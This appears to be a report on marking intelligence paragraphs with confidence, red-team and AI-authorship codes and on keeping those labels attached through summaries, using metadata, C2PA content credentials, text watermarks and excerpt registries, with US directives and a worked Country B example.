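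The audits are also old. Lawrence and Vincent (2026) report in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that in an August 2026 notice the Air Force still complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification, but they give no percentage from the notice.

Some errors come from copying marks too faithfully. The State Department Office of Inspector General found one overclassified document among 34. The error occurred because the person who prepared the document had copied the level and markings of an earlier one. An AI system that copies every mark it sees would repeat this mistake much faster.

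Auditors can at least check a security mark against a classification guide, which lists the facts an agency protects and the classification level of each. No similar guide could settle whether an analyst's confidence in a forecast about Country B is low or moderate. Confidence codes would therefore probably have a higher error rate than security marks, and auditors would find that rate harder to measure.

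### Codes for authorship, confidence and red-team purpose

A second bracket after the security mark could hold the new codes, in a fixed order:

| Field | Codes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | JUDGMENT | The agency's own view |
| | DISSENT | The view of a named office or agency that disagrees |
| | RED TEAM | An argument for an assigned position |
| Confidence | HIGH CONF, MOD CONF, LOW CONF | The level the analysts assigned |
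| | UNRATED | Nobody assigned a level |
| Authorship | MACHINE | An AI system drafted the paragraph |
| | MIXED | A person and an AI system both shaped it |
| | HUMAN | No AI system shaped its content |

Likelihood has no code because it already has a word beside the verb, where it is harder to remove.

The codes are longer than security marks so that an untrained reader can understand them. Shorter codes would also clash with existing marks. "C" for confidence would look like Confidential, and "S" for source would look like Secret. The government's new name for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI", causes a worse clash. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* (2026) quotes an Army official on "SI-enabled" tools, but in security marks "SI" already stands for special intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. If "SI" also stood for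 AI, a paragraph marked (TS//SI) would be ambiguous, so "MACHINE", which follows NGA's wording, is safer.

With invented security marks, the Country B sample might look like this:

> **(U) Country B: missile forces on the coast**
>
> (S//NF) (JUDGMENT//LOW CONF//MACHINE) Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one imagery pass and one untested source.
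>
> (S//NF) (DISSENT//UNRATED//MACHINE) One office reads the same imagery as preparation for an inland exercise and judges the move unlikely (20–45%).
>
> (S//NF) (RED TEAM//UNRATED//MACHINE) The red-team advocate, assigned to argue one side, accuses Country B of planning an attack. The advocate argues that one brigade is enough for deterrence, that a second is useful only for a first strike, and that the storm season is Country B's deadline.

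The sample was originally a single paragraph, but no single code could describe it, so it has to be split into three, one for each purpose. Directive 710 gives similar advice about secrecy, telling writers to avoid, where possible, putting text that needs a dissemination control in the same portion as text that doesn't. The regulation lets a writer mark only the main bullet when all the bullets beneath it have the same level. The new codes shouldn't allow this, because people often copy a single bullet.

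The codes replace the separate notice of AI authorship. The red-team paragraph still has a named advocate as well as a code, in case somebody copies a sentence without the bracketed code.

A code can also put the confidence level next to a likelihood. Directive 203 bars combining the two in one sentence, but that rule arguably doesn't apply to a code in brackets before the sentence.

Security marks affect which paragraphs people pass on, which makes the red-team code more important. If the red team had used only newspapers, its paragraph could be marked (U) while the agency's forecast and the dissent stayed at (S//NF). An official briefing an ally or a journalist could then share only the red team's argument. Without the red-team code, that paragraph would look like the agency's view.

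Caveats in Kwon's tests survived better in labelled fields than in brackets, so an agency should also test a labelled field such as "CONFIDENCE: LOW", even though it takes up more space.

### What keeps security marks attached

Security marks last partly because they have several kinds of support. The table uses the published American rules to compare them with the other labels.

| Support | Security marks | Confidence | Red-team purpose | AI authorship |
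|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the writer | Yes | Yes, in analytic products | None | Yes, with exceptions |
| Duty on anyone who reuses the text | Yes | Only if the new text is also an analytic product | None | Unclear |
| Training for everyone with access | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Systems that reject unmarked text | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Specific penalties | Yes | None found | None found | None found |

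The most important difference is in what people who reuse the text must copy. A policy aide who reuses a paragraph in a memo may have to copy its (S//NF) marking but be free to leave out "low confidence", because Directive 203 sets rules for how analysts express uncertainty in analytic products, and the memo isn't one. Directive 505 requires that recipients learn about AI authorship, but doesn't make clear whether this includes people who get the text third-hand.

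Everyone with access to classified information must receive training in the marking system. Training can change habits quickly. Some Justice Department staff had been recording decisions as "original" when they were only applying an existing one. The department reported 4,455 original decisions in the 2013 financial year and none in 2015. In a follow-up audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General attributed the drop to a better understanding of the two types of decision. It also mentioned new marking instructions and software, so training may not be the only cause. The drop shows that staff learned to sort decisions correctly, which is easier than judging the strength of evidence.

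Software checks marks more automatically. Directive 710 requires intelligence agencies to modify their systems to reject information that doesn't follow the official register of marks, unless they have a waiver. A writer who leaves out a mark then finds out before the document is sent out. This works well for missing marks but badly for wrong ones, because a Secret paragraph marked (U) is still correctly formatted. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, reported that all 13 of its members who examined derivative classification in 2013 found discrepancies, which they blamed partly on shortcomings in the marking software.

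The Pentagon now also wants AI to help choose the classification level. A memo of 5 October 2026 orders a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, with a small deployment due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. In November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a rollout meant to help the department manage its growing volume of classified material. The memo is about secrecy, but the same kind of tool could suggest a red-team or confidence code.

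Penalties also give people a reason to handle secrecy marks carefully. Executive Order 13526 allows sanctions that range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and people who leak secrets can go to prison. A briefer who drops "low confidence" faces no comparable penalty. Adding one would probably be a mistake, since a briefer afraid of punishment might avoid firm judgments or attach a low-confidence code to everything. Secrecy marks already have a similar problem. The Knight Institute argues that agencies classify by reflex, and it proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and giving awards to staff who successfully challenge a mark.

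A right to challenge would suit the new codes better than a penalty. Under Directive 710, authorised recipients who believe in good faith that a mark is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. An official who receives a paragraph marked HIGH CONF and finds that it rests on one untested source could use the same procedure.

### How an agency could adopt the codes

No American agency appears to have published codes of this kind for individual paragraphs. NGA's template is the closest example, but it applies to a whole product and covers only what the machine did.

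Directive 710 offers two routes. One is for an agency head to create marks for internal use, which would allow a trial without anyone else's agreement. But the directive bans these internal control marks from information that leaves the agency. If the new codes count as control marks, an agency would have to remove "RED TEAM" before sending the paragraph to readers who knew nothing about the exercise. A trial could show whether analysts use the codes correctly and whether the codes remain in internal summaries, but not whether they reach the White House.

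The other route is to propose a new mark for the official register, which all the agencies share. The register covers classification levels, release decisions and "other warnings", a category broad enough to include a red-team warning. A registered mark would get much of the support that existing marks have. The intelligence agencies' chief information officer has 60 days after a new register appears to update the technical specifications, and the agencies have a year to change their systems to recognise the marks and reject text that breaks the rules.

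The red-team code would be the best one to propose first because it has only two possible values, the writer always knows which is correct, and losing it does the most harm. Confidence codes could follow once an agency had checked that two analysts with the same evidence usually choose the same level.

### What Directive 505 asks of AI systems

Directive 505 adds two rules for marks when an AI system writes the new text. Under the first, AI should be designed to comply with the handling requirements of the data it analyses and, "as appropriate and feasible", carry them forward. Under the second, agencies must keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs to the maximum extent practicable. "Handling requirements" clearly includes NOFORN but probably not confidence levels, which concern belief rather than handling. The traceability rule is more useful for confidence levels,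 because software that can trace a sentence to its source paragraph can look up that paragraph's confidence level.

The second rule applies to AI systems that could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data they have been exposed to. Each agency's chief AI officer decides which systems could do so. By default, ODNI requires output from these systems to take the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all the data the system has been exposed to. Staff may apply different marks if classification guidance supports them. Output from other AI systems gets the same marks as comparable material produced without AI.

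Suppose an agency trains a model on 10,000 unclassified reports and one Top Secret report, and its AI officer finds that the model could reproduce parts of them. Everything the model writes is then Top Secret by default, including a summary of this morning's newspaper. An analyst could use a guide to lower that mark, but someone would have to do this for every summary.

The default is cautious for good reason, since nobody can inspect a model and list which of its sentences draw on the secret report. But the default fits poorly with Directive 710, which calls for the lowest appropriate classification and tells staff to choose the lower level when in significant doubt.

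Databases created the same problem before AI did. When a query returns mixed records and the software can't work out the correct marks, the regulation sets the default at the highest level in the database. It also requires a warning on every page that some of the content may belong at a lower level, and forbids anyone to use the page as a source for marking other documents. Users must use the classification guide instead. A similar warning would be worth adding to AI summaries whose confidence codes are uncertain. It could read "Confidence not traced: do not quote without the original", which would prevent a guess from becoming the source for the next summary.

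### Why the highest mark suits secrecy but not confidence

Security levels rise from Unclassified to Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A summary that draws on a Confidential paragraph and a Secret one is marked Secret, because it may reveal something from either. Controls also carry over, so one NOFORN paragraph makes the whole summary NOFORN. A program can apply this rule without understanding the text, and the order of the paragraphs doesn't affect the result. A mark that is too high may delay a report to an ally, and one that is too low may lead to a source's death.

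Even for secrecy, the highest mark among the inputs is sometimes too low for the output. Several harmless facts, such as a ship's departure date, its stores and its crew's vaccinations, can add up to a secret. Directive 505 requires people who set classification rules for AI outputs to consider this effect, which it calls classification by compilation. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence and Vincent that declassifying material with AI could make it easier for adversaries to piece secrets together.

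Confidence cannot follow any rule of this kind, because the confidence in a combined judgment depends on how the pieces of evidence relate to each other. The analyst in the earlier example found 20 past situations, and the brigade moved in 13 of them. A second analyst has also found 20 situations, with 13 moves. Both analysts estimate 65% and call their confidence low because 20 cases aren't many.

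If the two analysts found different situations, their combined evidence is 26 moves in 40 cases. Five new cases without a move would lower the estimate to 26 out of 45, or about 58%, which is still "likely". If they found the same 20 situations, combining their evidence adds nothing, and the five new cases would still lower the estimate to 52%, a "roughly even chance". The first combination is firmer than the second, but a program that receives only the two LOW CONF labels cannot tell them apart.

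Confidence can also fall when claims are combined. "Country B will move a second brigade and then attack" is true only if both parts are true. If the evidence for either part is poor, the evidence for the whole sentence is poor too, even if the evidence for the other part is excellent.

AI authorship should carry into summaries more like secrecy does. A reader may want to know if an AI system shaped any part of a paragraph, so a summary with even one machine-written source can't be marked HUMAN. But once AI systems summarise most products, almost nothing will keep the HUMAN code. Readers will then find it hard to tell an analyst's judgment reworded by an AI system from a judgment the AI system made. One solution, based on the regulation's "Derived From" line, is to record the source paragraph's authorship code alongside the summary's.

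### Merging three paragraphs

Suppose an AI system has to summarise these three paragraphs for one slide:

> (U) (JUDGMENT//HIGH CONF//HUMAN) Country B almost certainly (95–99%) has one missile brigade on its coast. Commercial satellites have photographed it twelve times.
>
> (S//NF) (JUDGMENT//LOW CONF//MACHINE) Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days, judging by one imagery pass and one untested source.
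>
> (C) (RED TEAM//UNRATED//MACHINE) The red-team advocate accuses Country B of planning an attack.

A careless summary might read "Country B has one missile brigade on its coast and will send a second to attack." Its security mark is easy to work out. The highest level is Secret and one paragraph is NOFORN, so the sentence is (S//NF). No confidence code fits it:

| Rule for the merged code | Code | Effect on the reader |
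|---|---|---|
| Take the highest confidence | HIGH CONF | The forecast and the attack look well supported |
| Take the lowest confidence | LOW CONF | The brigade in twelve photographs looks doubtful, and the attack looks like an agency judgment |
| Apply any red-team code to everything | RED TEAM | The agency's two judgments look like advocacy |

Averaging HIGH and LOW to get MOD CONF would be even worse, because that label fits none of the three claims. The problem is the sentence itself, which joins claims with different purposes and evidence, and turns the red team's accusation into the reason for the agency's forecast.

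The better summary keeps the claims apart:

> (U) (JUDGMENT//HIGH CONF//MIXED) Country B almost certainly has one missile brigade on its coast.
>
> (S//NF) (JUDGMENT//LOW CONF//MACHINE) A second brigade is likely to arrive there within 60 days. This judgment is based on one imagery pass and one untested source.
>
> (C) (RED TEAM//UNRATED//MACHINE) The red-team advocate argues that Country B is planning an attack.

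The slide as a whole is SECRET//NOFORN. It has no overall confidence level, and the software shouldn't produce one. Separate marks also make sharing easier. The first line can go to anyone, but none of the three claims could have gone to foreign allies if they had been merged into one sentence.

If the slide has room for only one line, the AI system should leave out whole claims instead of merging them, because an omitted claim misleads fewer people than a mislabeled one. It should drop the red-team argument first and probably keep the forecast.

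Sometimes the reader needs one conclusion drawn from several paragraphs, such as whether Country B could fight on two fronts. That conclusion is a new judgment, so it needs a new confidence level from a person who has weighed the evidence together. Until someone provides one, the code should be UNRATED.

### Over-marking in systems that track labels

Information-flow control automates this bookkeeping. Software labels each piece of data, works out the label for anything a program makes from that data, and checks the result against the permissions of the person or system receiving it. The software can follow each value through an ordinary program, but a language model is harder to track because any word it writes may depend on anything in its input. The cautious solution is to give the output the combined labels of every document in that input.

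That leads to over-marking, which gets worse as the model reads more. Suppose 5% of an agency's documents are NOFORN, and an AI assistant reads 30 documents, chosen independently, to answer a question. The chance that at least one is NOFORN is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

so 79% of answers would be NOFORN, although only one document in 20 is. With five documents, the figure falls to 23%. The answers then feed into other documents, which inherit the mark in turn. Over-marked answers slow down sharing with allies, and staff who see NOFORN on everything may stop taking it seriously.

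Software can narrow the labels by finding out which documents affected the answer. It removes one document, asks the question again and checks whether the answer changes, then repeats this for each document, so 30 documents require 30 extra runs. The test can also miss Secret sources, which is dangerous. If two Secret documents contain the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test would show that neither affected the answer even though the fact came from them.

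In a safer design for summaries, the software gives the model one paragraph at a time to shorten and attaches the codes itself. It then updates the authorship code and puts the shortened paragraphs on the slide. The model never receives the codes, so it can't drop or alter them. It also can't support the forecast with a reason taken from the red team, because it doesn't have the red-team text when it shortens the forecast. If the model was trained on classified data, Directive 505's default still applies to the security marks, but the confidence and red-team codes would remain correct.

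The copied codes remain correct only if the shortened paragraph makes the same claim as the original, and software that copies codes can't check that. A paragraph might keep its LOW CONF code even though "likely" has become "will", the kind of change that Belem and colleagues measured. Somebody still has to compare the text with its source, at least for the most important judgments.

This design also loses connections between paragraphs. It would never show that two of them rely on the same untested source, which an analyst reading the full product might notice. It suits routine briefing slides better than a major estimate, where the connections are much of the value.

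An agency that tests a tracking system should measure over-marking as well as label survival. A program that stamps LOW CONF on every paragraph would preserve every low-confidence label, but if only 40 of 200 paragraphs were low-confidence, it would put the wrong code on the other 160. The fairest single check is the share of all paragraphs with the correct code, which for this program is 20%.

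## Attaching provenance to files and recovering it from an excerpt

People can leave out any label they can see, so an agency can keep a second copy of its labels in a form that software can read, for use when the visible ones are missing. Provenance metadata is machine-readable data, stored in a file or alongside it, that records who or what made a text, from what material, and when. A statistical watermark is a pattern in an AI system's choice of words. A registry is a searchable store of original products, where someone with only an excerpt can find the product it came from.

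### Metadata in American and NATO files

American intelligence files already contain machine-readable security marks. ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata* specifies how to write them in XML, a format that puts named tags around pieces of text. The tag around a Secret paragraph holds its classification and controls as separate fields. Software can print "(S//NF)" from those fields, check them against the marking rules and help decide who may open the paragraph. ODNI's *Rollup Guidance for ISM* covers how software works out a document's overall mark from the marks on its parts.

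Like the printed marks, these tags deal only with secrecy. ODNI's *IC Technical Specifications* lists dozens of other formats, including Source Citations, Multi Audience Tearline and Analysis Assertion, but none of their names refers to confidence, likelihood or red-team purpose.

An agency could add those labels with the Trusted Data Format. ODNI's *XML Data Encoding Specification for Trusted Data Format* describes a package that binds data to "assertion metadata", meaning statements about the data. The agency could add a statement giving each paragraph's purpose, confidence level and authorship.

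NATO's STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, and its STANAG 4778 defines ways to bind metadata to a file or message. The metadata can go inside the file, in a wrapper around it or in a separate record. ODNI lets coalition forces use the Trusted Data Format but doesn't require it, so software may have to translate an American label when a product goes to an ally. If the receiving format has no field for confidence, the confidence label could be lost.

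AI systems often return their answers in JSON, a simpler format than XML for exchanging data between programs. *JSON-ISM* aims to provide security marks for whole JSON documents and for each portion within them. An AI system that fills in one record per claim could therefore return the claim's security mark, likelihood and confidence level together.

All of this metadata is part of the file's structure. The tags may survive if an analyst copies a paragraph between two programs that both support them, but pasting it into a chat window or a plain email carries over only the characters. Retyping the paragraph or taking a screenshot of it also loses the tags. A summary is a new text, so it has tags only if the summarising software adds them.

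### C2PA Content Credentials in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, an open standard used mostly for photographs and video. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of it. Version 2.3 of the specification, *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026), came out in January 2026 and added support for plain text documents.

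A manifest is the record that goes with a file. It can list what somebody did to the file and when, and which earlier files went into it. To bind the manifest to the file, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The manifest includes the hash, and the publisher signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone changes "low confidence" to "high confidence" in the Country B sample, the recalculated hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. A valid signature shows that the signer issued those words with that manifest, but not that the manifest is true.

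A photograph's file format has room for a manifest, but plain text consists only of characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains how C2PA embeds a manifest in text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally determine which version of the preceding character is displayed. C2PA assigns one selector to each of the 256 possible values of a byte and writes the manifest as a string of selectors. A 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to the Country B sample, which has fewer than 700 visible ones.

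Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the manifest in a single wrapper at the end of the text. To check the text, another code library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, removes the wrapper, converts equivalent characters to one standard form and then calculates the hash, because the text may have passed through a clipboard. Someone who copies the whole text can therefore still verify it, unless a program deletes the invisible characters along the way.

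The method doesn't work for excerpts. A paragraph copied from the middle has no wrapper. The last paragraph may include the wrapper, but the hash covers all the visible text, so the check fails just as it would if somebody had tampered with the words. Encypher's software also treats more than one wrapper as an error, so if an aide pastes two signed assessments into one memo, the memo fails the check.

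An agency could make individual paragraphs verifiable by hashing them in a Merkle tree, the method C2PA's rules for video use to let a checker verify one fragment of a file. For a product with 16 paragraphs, software would hash each paragraph, combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one hash was left for the agency to sign. Someone with a single paragraph could then verify it with four other hashes, totaling 128 bytes. Those hashes would have to accompany the paragraph or be available from a registry, and the paragraph would have to be complete.

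Constable and Hadley also object that the text method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode has dropped or discouraged several earlier schemes for putting information in invisible characters, partly because such characters can interfere with searching and display. Constable and Hadley think this method is unlikely to do so. They suggest that the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable format, may have made the work urgent. They say Microsoft was going to argue that the requirement should not cover plain text.

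Security is probably a bigger obstacle for an intelligence agency. Invisible characters make it easy to smuggle data out of a classified network, so a careful administrator would filter them out where text leaves the network. The manifest would then be lost as the product leaves the agency's control.

Encypher describes two alternatives in version 2.4 of the standard. One is a visible block of code in a comment or at the top of a file, and the other puts the manifest, or a link to it, in the code of a web page. C2PA also allows manifests in a separate repository, which avoids hidden characters. An agency would have to decide which fields are compulsory, since C2PA's *Content Credentials* encourages developers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included. That option suits a photographer who wants privacy, but not a red team whose labels need to stay attached.

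The standard may also be less secure than its signatures suggest. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), one of whom lists a National Security Agency address, analysed C2PA with formal methods, which test the logic of a security protocol mathematically. In a non-technical summary with the same title (2026), they call C2PA promising but warn against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. C2PA had announced stronger validation and tamper detection two months earlier. An agency could still use a manifest to carry labels between its own systems, but a commander shouldn't treat a valid manifest as proof.

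### What a citation of an AI tool must contain

Metadata can hold only what somebody recorded when the product was written. ODNI's December 2024 citation standard, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, sets out what to record for AI tools. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. ODNI lists the standard under Directive 206, which covers sourcing.

According to Pangea Research, a citation of an AI tool needs enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust its output. A guide to the standard, *ICS 206–01*, lists the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, and the model's version and settings. Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence software, repeats the standard's example for generative AI, which names the platform and quotes the prompt.

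A citation for the red-team argument in the Country B sample might read as follows, with every detail invented:

> *Text generated on 4 March by Drafting Assistant 3.1, temperature 0.2. Training data: public text to 2025 and unclassified agency reports. Performance: kept the likelihood term in 470 of 500 test summaries. Prompt: "Argue as strongly as you can that Country B is planning an attack."*

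Readers can use this citation to check the tool. Because it includes the prompt, they can also see that somebody asked for a one-sided argument, even if the red-team label has disappeared. But the citation is in an endnote, so a reader who receives only a quoted sentence has to find the original first.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently the next time, so the agency has to save the answer as well as the prompt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and Directive 206 gives a chat session transcript as an example. The directive predates AI chatbots, but a session with one fits the description. If a product states how long its judgments remain valid, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. This year the CIA withdrew or revised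 products from as far back as 2015, so agencies would do well to keep AI transcripts for as long as they keep the products that used them.

The standard also has a rule for providers that aren't the original source of their data. Their citations should say who created the data, where it is held and what the provider changed. A similar rule for summaries would require an AI system to cite the original product, name the model that shortened it and list any labels the model left out.

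It is less clear whether an agency has to cite its own model when the model drafts a product from secret reports. The standard's title refers to publicly and commercially available information and open-source intelligence. Bob Wilkinson, who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard also applies to analysis that draws on all kinds of sources. His statement could mean that it applies only to the public and commercial information within such analysis.

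### Watermarks in the choice of words

A watermark in the wording doesn't depend on the file, so it can survive retyping. An AI model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several plausible options. In a scheme University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into two groups, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. The division changes from token to token, so a reader sees ordinary prose.

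A detector that has the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens came from the favoured groups. These are the marked tokens. The detection score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the excerpt, g is the number of marked tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary in the favoured group. In text without the watermark, chance would mark the same share of tokens. The top line is the number of marked tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. A score of 4 means the count is four standard deviations above what chance would produce.

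If half the vocabulary is favoured at each step (γ = 0.5) and 70% of the tokens in the watermarked text come from the favoured half, the calculation for 25 tokens is (17.5 − 12.5) / √(25 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.

| Tokens | Marked tokens expected by chance | Marked tokens at 70% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 140 | 5.7 |

The main judgment in the Country B sample has about 25 tokens, so one quoted sentence is too short to identify at a threshold of 4. A lower threshold would catch more short excerpts but also wrongly flag more human writing. Text without a watermark reaches a score of 4 about once in 32,000 excerpts, and a score of 2 about once in 44. An agency that checked 100,000 human-written paragraphs would wrongly flag about three at a threshold of 4 and about 2,300 at a threshold of 2.

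Even 100 tokens are too few for reliable detection, because the 70% is an average and about half of the watermarked excerpts of that length would score below 4. Detecting 95% of watermarked excerpts requires about 190 tokens, or roughly 140 words, which is longer than the whole Country B sample.

Mixing the excerpt with other text also lowers the score. Suppose an aide puts 100 watermarked tokens into a memo with 200 of her own. The memo has 70 marked tokens from the excerpt and about 100 by chance from her own writing, so its score is (170 − 150) / √75, or 2.3. Checking shorter stretches of the memo separately would work better, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

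Intelligence writing is hard to watermark because it gives a model little choice of words. Directive 203 fixes the likelihood terms, and names, dates and places have to be right. If these constraints reduced the share of marked tokens from 70% to 60%, an excerpt would need 400 tokens instead of 100 to reach an average score of 4. Sentences that software builds from a record and a template have almost no room for a watermark. The stricter format therefore weakens this check on AI authorship, even though it protects likelihood and red-team labels.

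The best-known watermark in use is SynthID-Text, which Google applies to text from its Gemini models. It chooses tokens differently from the Maryland scheme, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly, but it also needs enough text to work. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The test shows that a company can watermark text at scale without annoying its users, but it didn't cover short quotations in memos. Google warns developers that the watermark is weaker in factual answers, where the wording can vary less, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

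Paraphrasing weakens the Maryland scheme too. In a later study, the Maryland researchers found that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, a detector set to allow one false alarm in 100,000 needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark. Someone who rewrites text to remove a watermark can usually succeed, so the absence of a watermark proves little.

Copying, retyping and taking a screenshot all preserve the words, so a long enough passage keeps its watermark. Somebody has to convert a screenshot back into text before checking for the watermark, but a few misread words do little harm. A summary uses new words, so it loses the watermark. If the model that writes the summary adds its own watermark, the summary will contain that one, even when a human analyst wrote the original.

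A watermark of this kind also records only AI authorship, so it can't supply a missing confidence level or dissent. An agency could use a separate secret key for red-team work, so that a detector could recognise a long red-team passage without its label, but the sentence "Country B means to attack" would still be much too short to recognise.

Directive 505 gives a watermark as an example of how to notify recipients. If that watermark can be detected only with a key, it is a weak safeguard, because most recipients won't have the key.

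### Matching an excerpt to the stored original

A registry can recover an excerpt's labels even if nothing is attached to the excerpt. The agency stores every product and its labels in the registry at release, and software compares the excerpt with the stored text. If they match, the reader gets the confidence level, the dissent and any red-team label, along with the paragraphs around the quotation.

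American agencies already keep much of the material for a registry, because Directive 206 requires them to submit identical versions of their record copies to the Library of National Intelligence or its successor. The registry would need a field for each label and a way to search that collection by excerpt. It would also have to cover products outside the directive, including red-team papers if the agency doesn't count them as analytic products.

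The simplest search uses an identifier instead of the text. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Identifier* defines one that is unique across all agencies and meant to last indefinitely. ODNI says that identifiers containing names, dates or organisations become meaningless after recalls and reorganisations. Directive 206 allows an agency that downgrades or sanitises a product to keep only the identifier from a source note, because the identifier is unclassified and releasable.

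That identifier leads to the source that a product cites, not to the product itself. If a second assessment cites the Country B sample, its readers can use the identifier to find the sample and the missing labels. But a briefer doesn't have to cite anything on a slide. The permission may not extend to public release either, since the directive doesn't specify whether a bare identifier counts as sourcing information that agencies must remove. An agency could solve part of the problem by printing the product's own identifier and a paragraph number in the mark at the start of each paragraph. Anyone who kept the mark, even in a screenshot, could then look up the rest of the product.

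If the excerpt has no identifier, the software has to search by wording. Exact matching ignores differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks, then looks for the same words in the same order. It is fast, and the reader can see which sentence matched, but it fails if even one word has changed.

Fuzzy matching looks for partial overlap. A common method takes every run of three consecutive words in the excerpt and counts how many appear in the original. The table shows this method applied to the main judgment of the Country B sample, counting "(55–80%)" as one word.

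| Excerpt | Runs found in the original |
|---|---|
| "Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days" | 14 of 14 |
| "Country B will move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days" | 10 of 12 |
| "Country B is unlikely to move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days" | 9 of 14 |
| "A second brigade is likely to arrive on Country B's coast in the next two months" | 0 of 14 |

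A threshold of 60% finds the version that has lost its likelihood, which is what the registry is for. It also finds the version that reverses the judgment, but misses the fair paraphrase in the last row. Software that compares meanings would probably find the paraphrase. It uses an AI model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But sentences on the same subject also tend to get similar lists, whether or not they agree, so the software may return a product that contradicts the excerpt.

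False matches become common as the registry grows. If it holds a million paragraphs, and an unrelated paragraph has a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, each search returns about ten wrong paragraphs. Exact matching also produces false matches on stock phrases. "We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one imagery pass and one untested source" could appear word for word in many products.

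A wrong match can do more harm than no match, because it may attach another product's "high confidence" to a weak forecast. The software should therefore show the candidate products with their dates and surrounding text, and let the reader choose. It should never copy a label into a memo automatically after a fuzzy match. When several products match equally well, it can prompt the reader for the sentence before or after the quotation.

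Access is the hardest part of the design. A reader who isn't cleared for the original can't see its source description and may not be allowed to know that the original exists, so even confirming a match is risky. A foreign spy could type in "Country B will likely move a second missile brigade to its coast" and learn from the answer whether an American agency had written it. Storing hashes instead of text wouldn't prevent this, because the spy could hash guesses and compare them with the stored hashes.

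The registry should therefore accept searches only from identified users and log them. A user with full access would see the original, and one with less access would see the labels the agency has approved for that level. The search should also cover any tearline version of a product, so that a reader with lower clearance can get that version's labels without learning about the rest. Other users could get the identifier and a contact, or the same "no result" message they would get if the product didn't exist. The search box also has to be on a network approved for the excerpt's classification, since pasting a Secret paragraph into an unclassified system is a security breach.

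These limits exclude many of the readers who most need a registry, such as a journalist who receives a leaked paragraph or a member of the public who hears an official quote one. For them, the agency could offer a public registry of the products it has released.

### Recalling a product that people have already quoted

Some labels have to be added after a product comes out. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, every quotation that relies on that source needs a warning, including those in memos written years earlier. A signature from 2021 will still be valid in 2026 and a watermark won't change, so neither will show the new warning. A registry can add the warning to its entry, where the next person who looks up the quotation will see it.

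ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) sets the rules for such warnings. Agencies may use only five terms for them:

| Term | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|
| Administrative revision | A change that doesn't affect the substance, such as a spelling correction |
| Substantive revision | A change of substance that doesn't invalidate the product |
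| Administrative recall | A withdrawal for technical, legal or policy reasons, such as a wrong classification |
| Substantive recall | A withdrawal over serious doubts about the information, the source or the judgments |
| FISA-compliance recall | A withdrawal to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |

The agency must notify everyone who received the original, explain the reason and tell them what to do. Where possible, the notice reuses the original's serial number and links to it electronically. Agencies must also be able to find their own later products that repeat or rely on the recalled one, and warn the recipients of those products. ODNI wants all of this in a shared database that users can consult. ODNI's *Revision Recall* provides a machine-readable format for the notices. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still lists the 2020 rules, but under the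 same notice of review as the directives.

A registry would have to handle cases like the one on 20 February 2026, when the CIA announced that Director John Ratcliffe had ordered the "retraction or substantive revision" of 19 intelligence products (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of the agency's reports from the past decade. Internal reviewers led by Deputy Director Michael Ellis agreed that the products fell short of analytic standards and weren't independent of political considerations. The CIA published redacted versions of three of them, dated 2015, 2020 and 2021, on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, contraceptive shortages during the pandemic, and women in white extremist movements.

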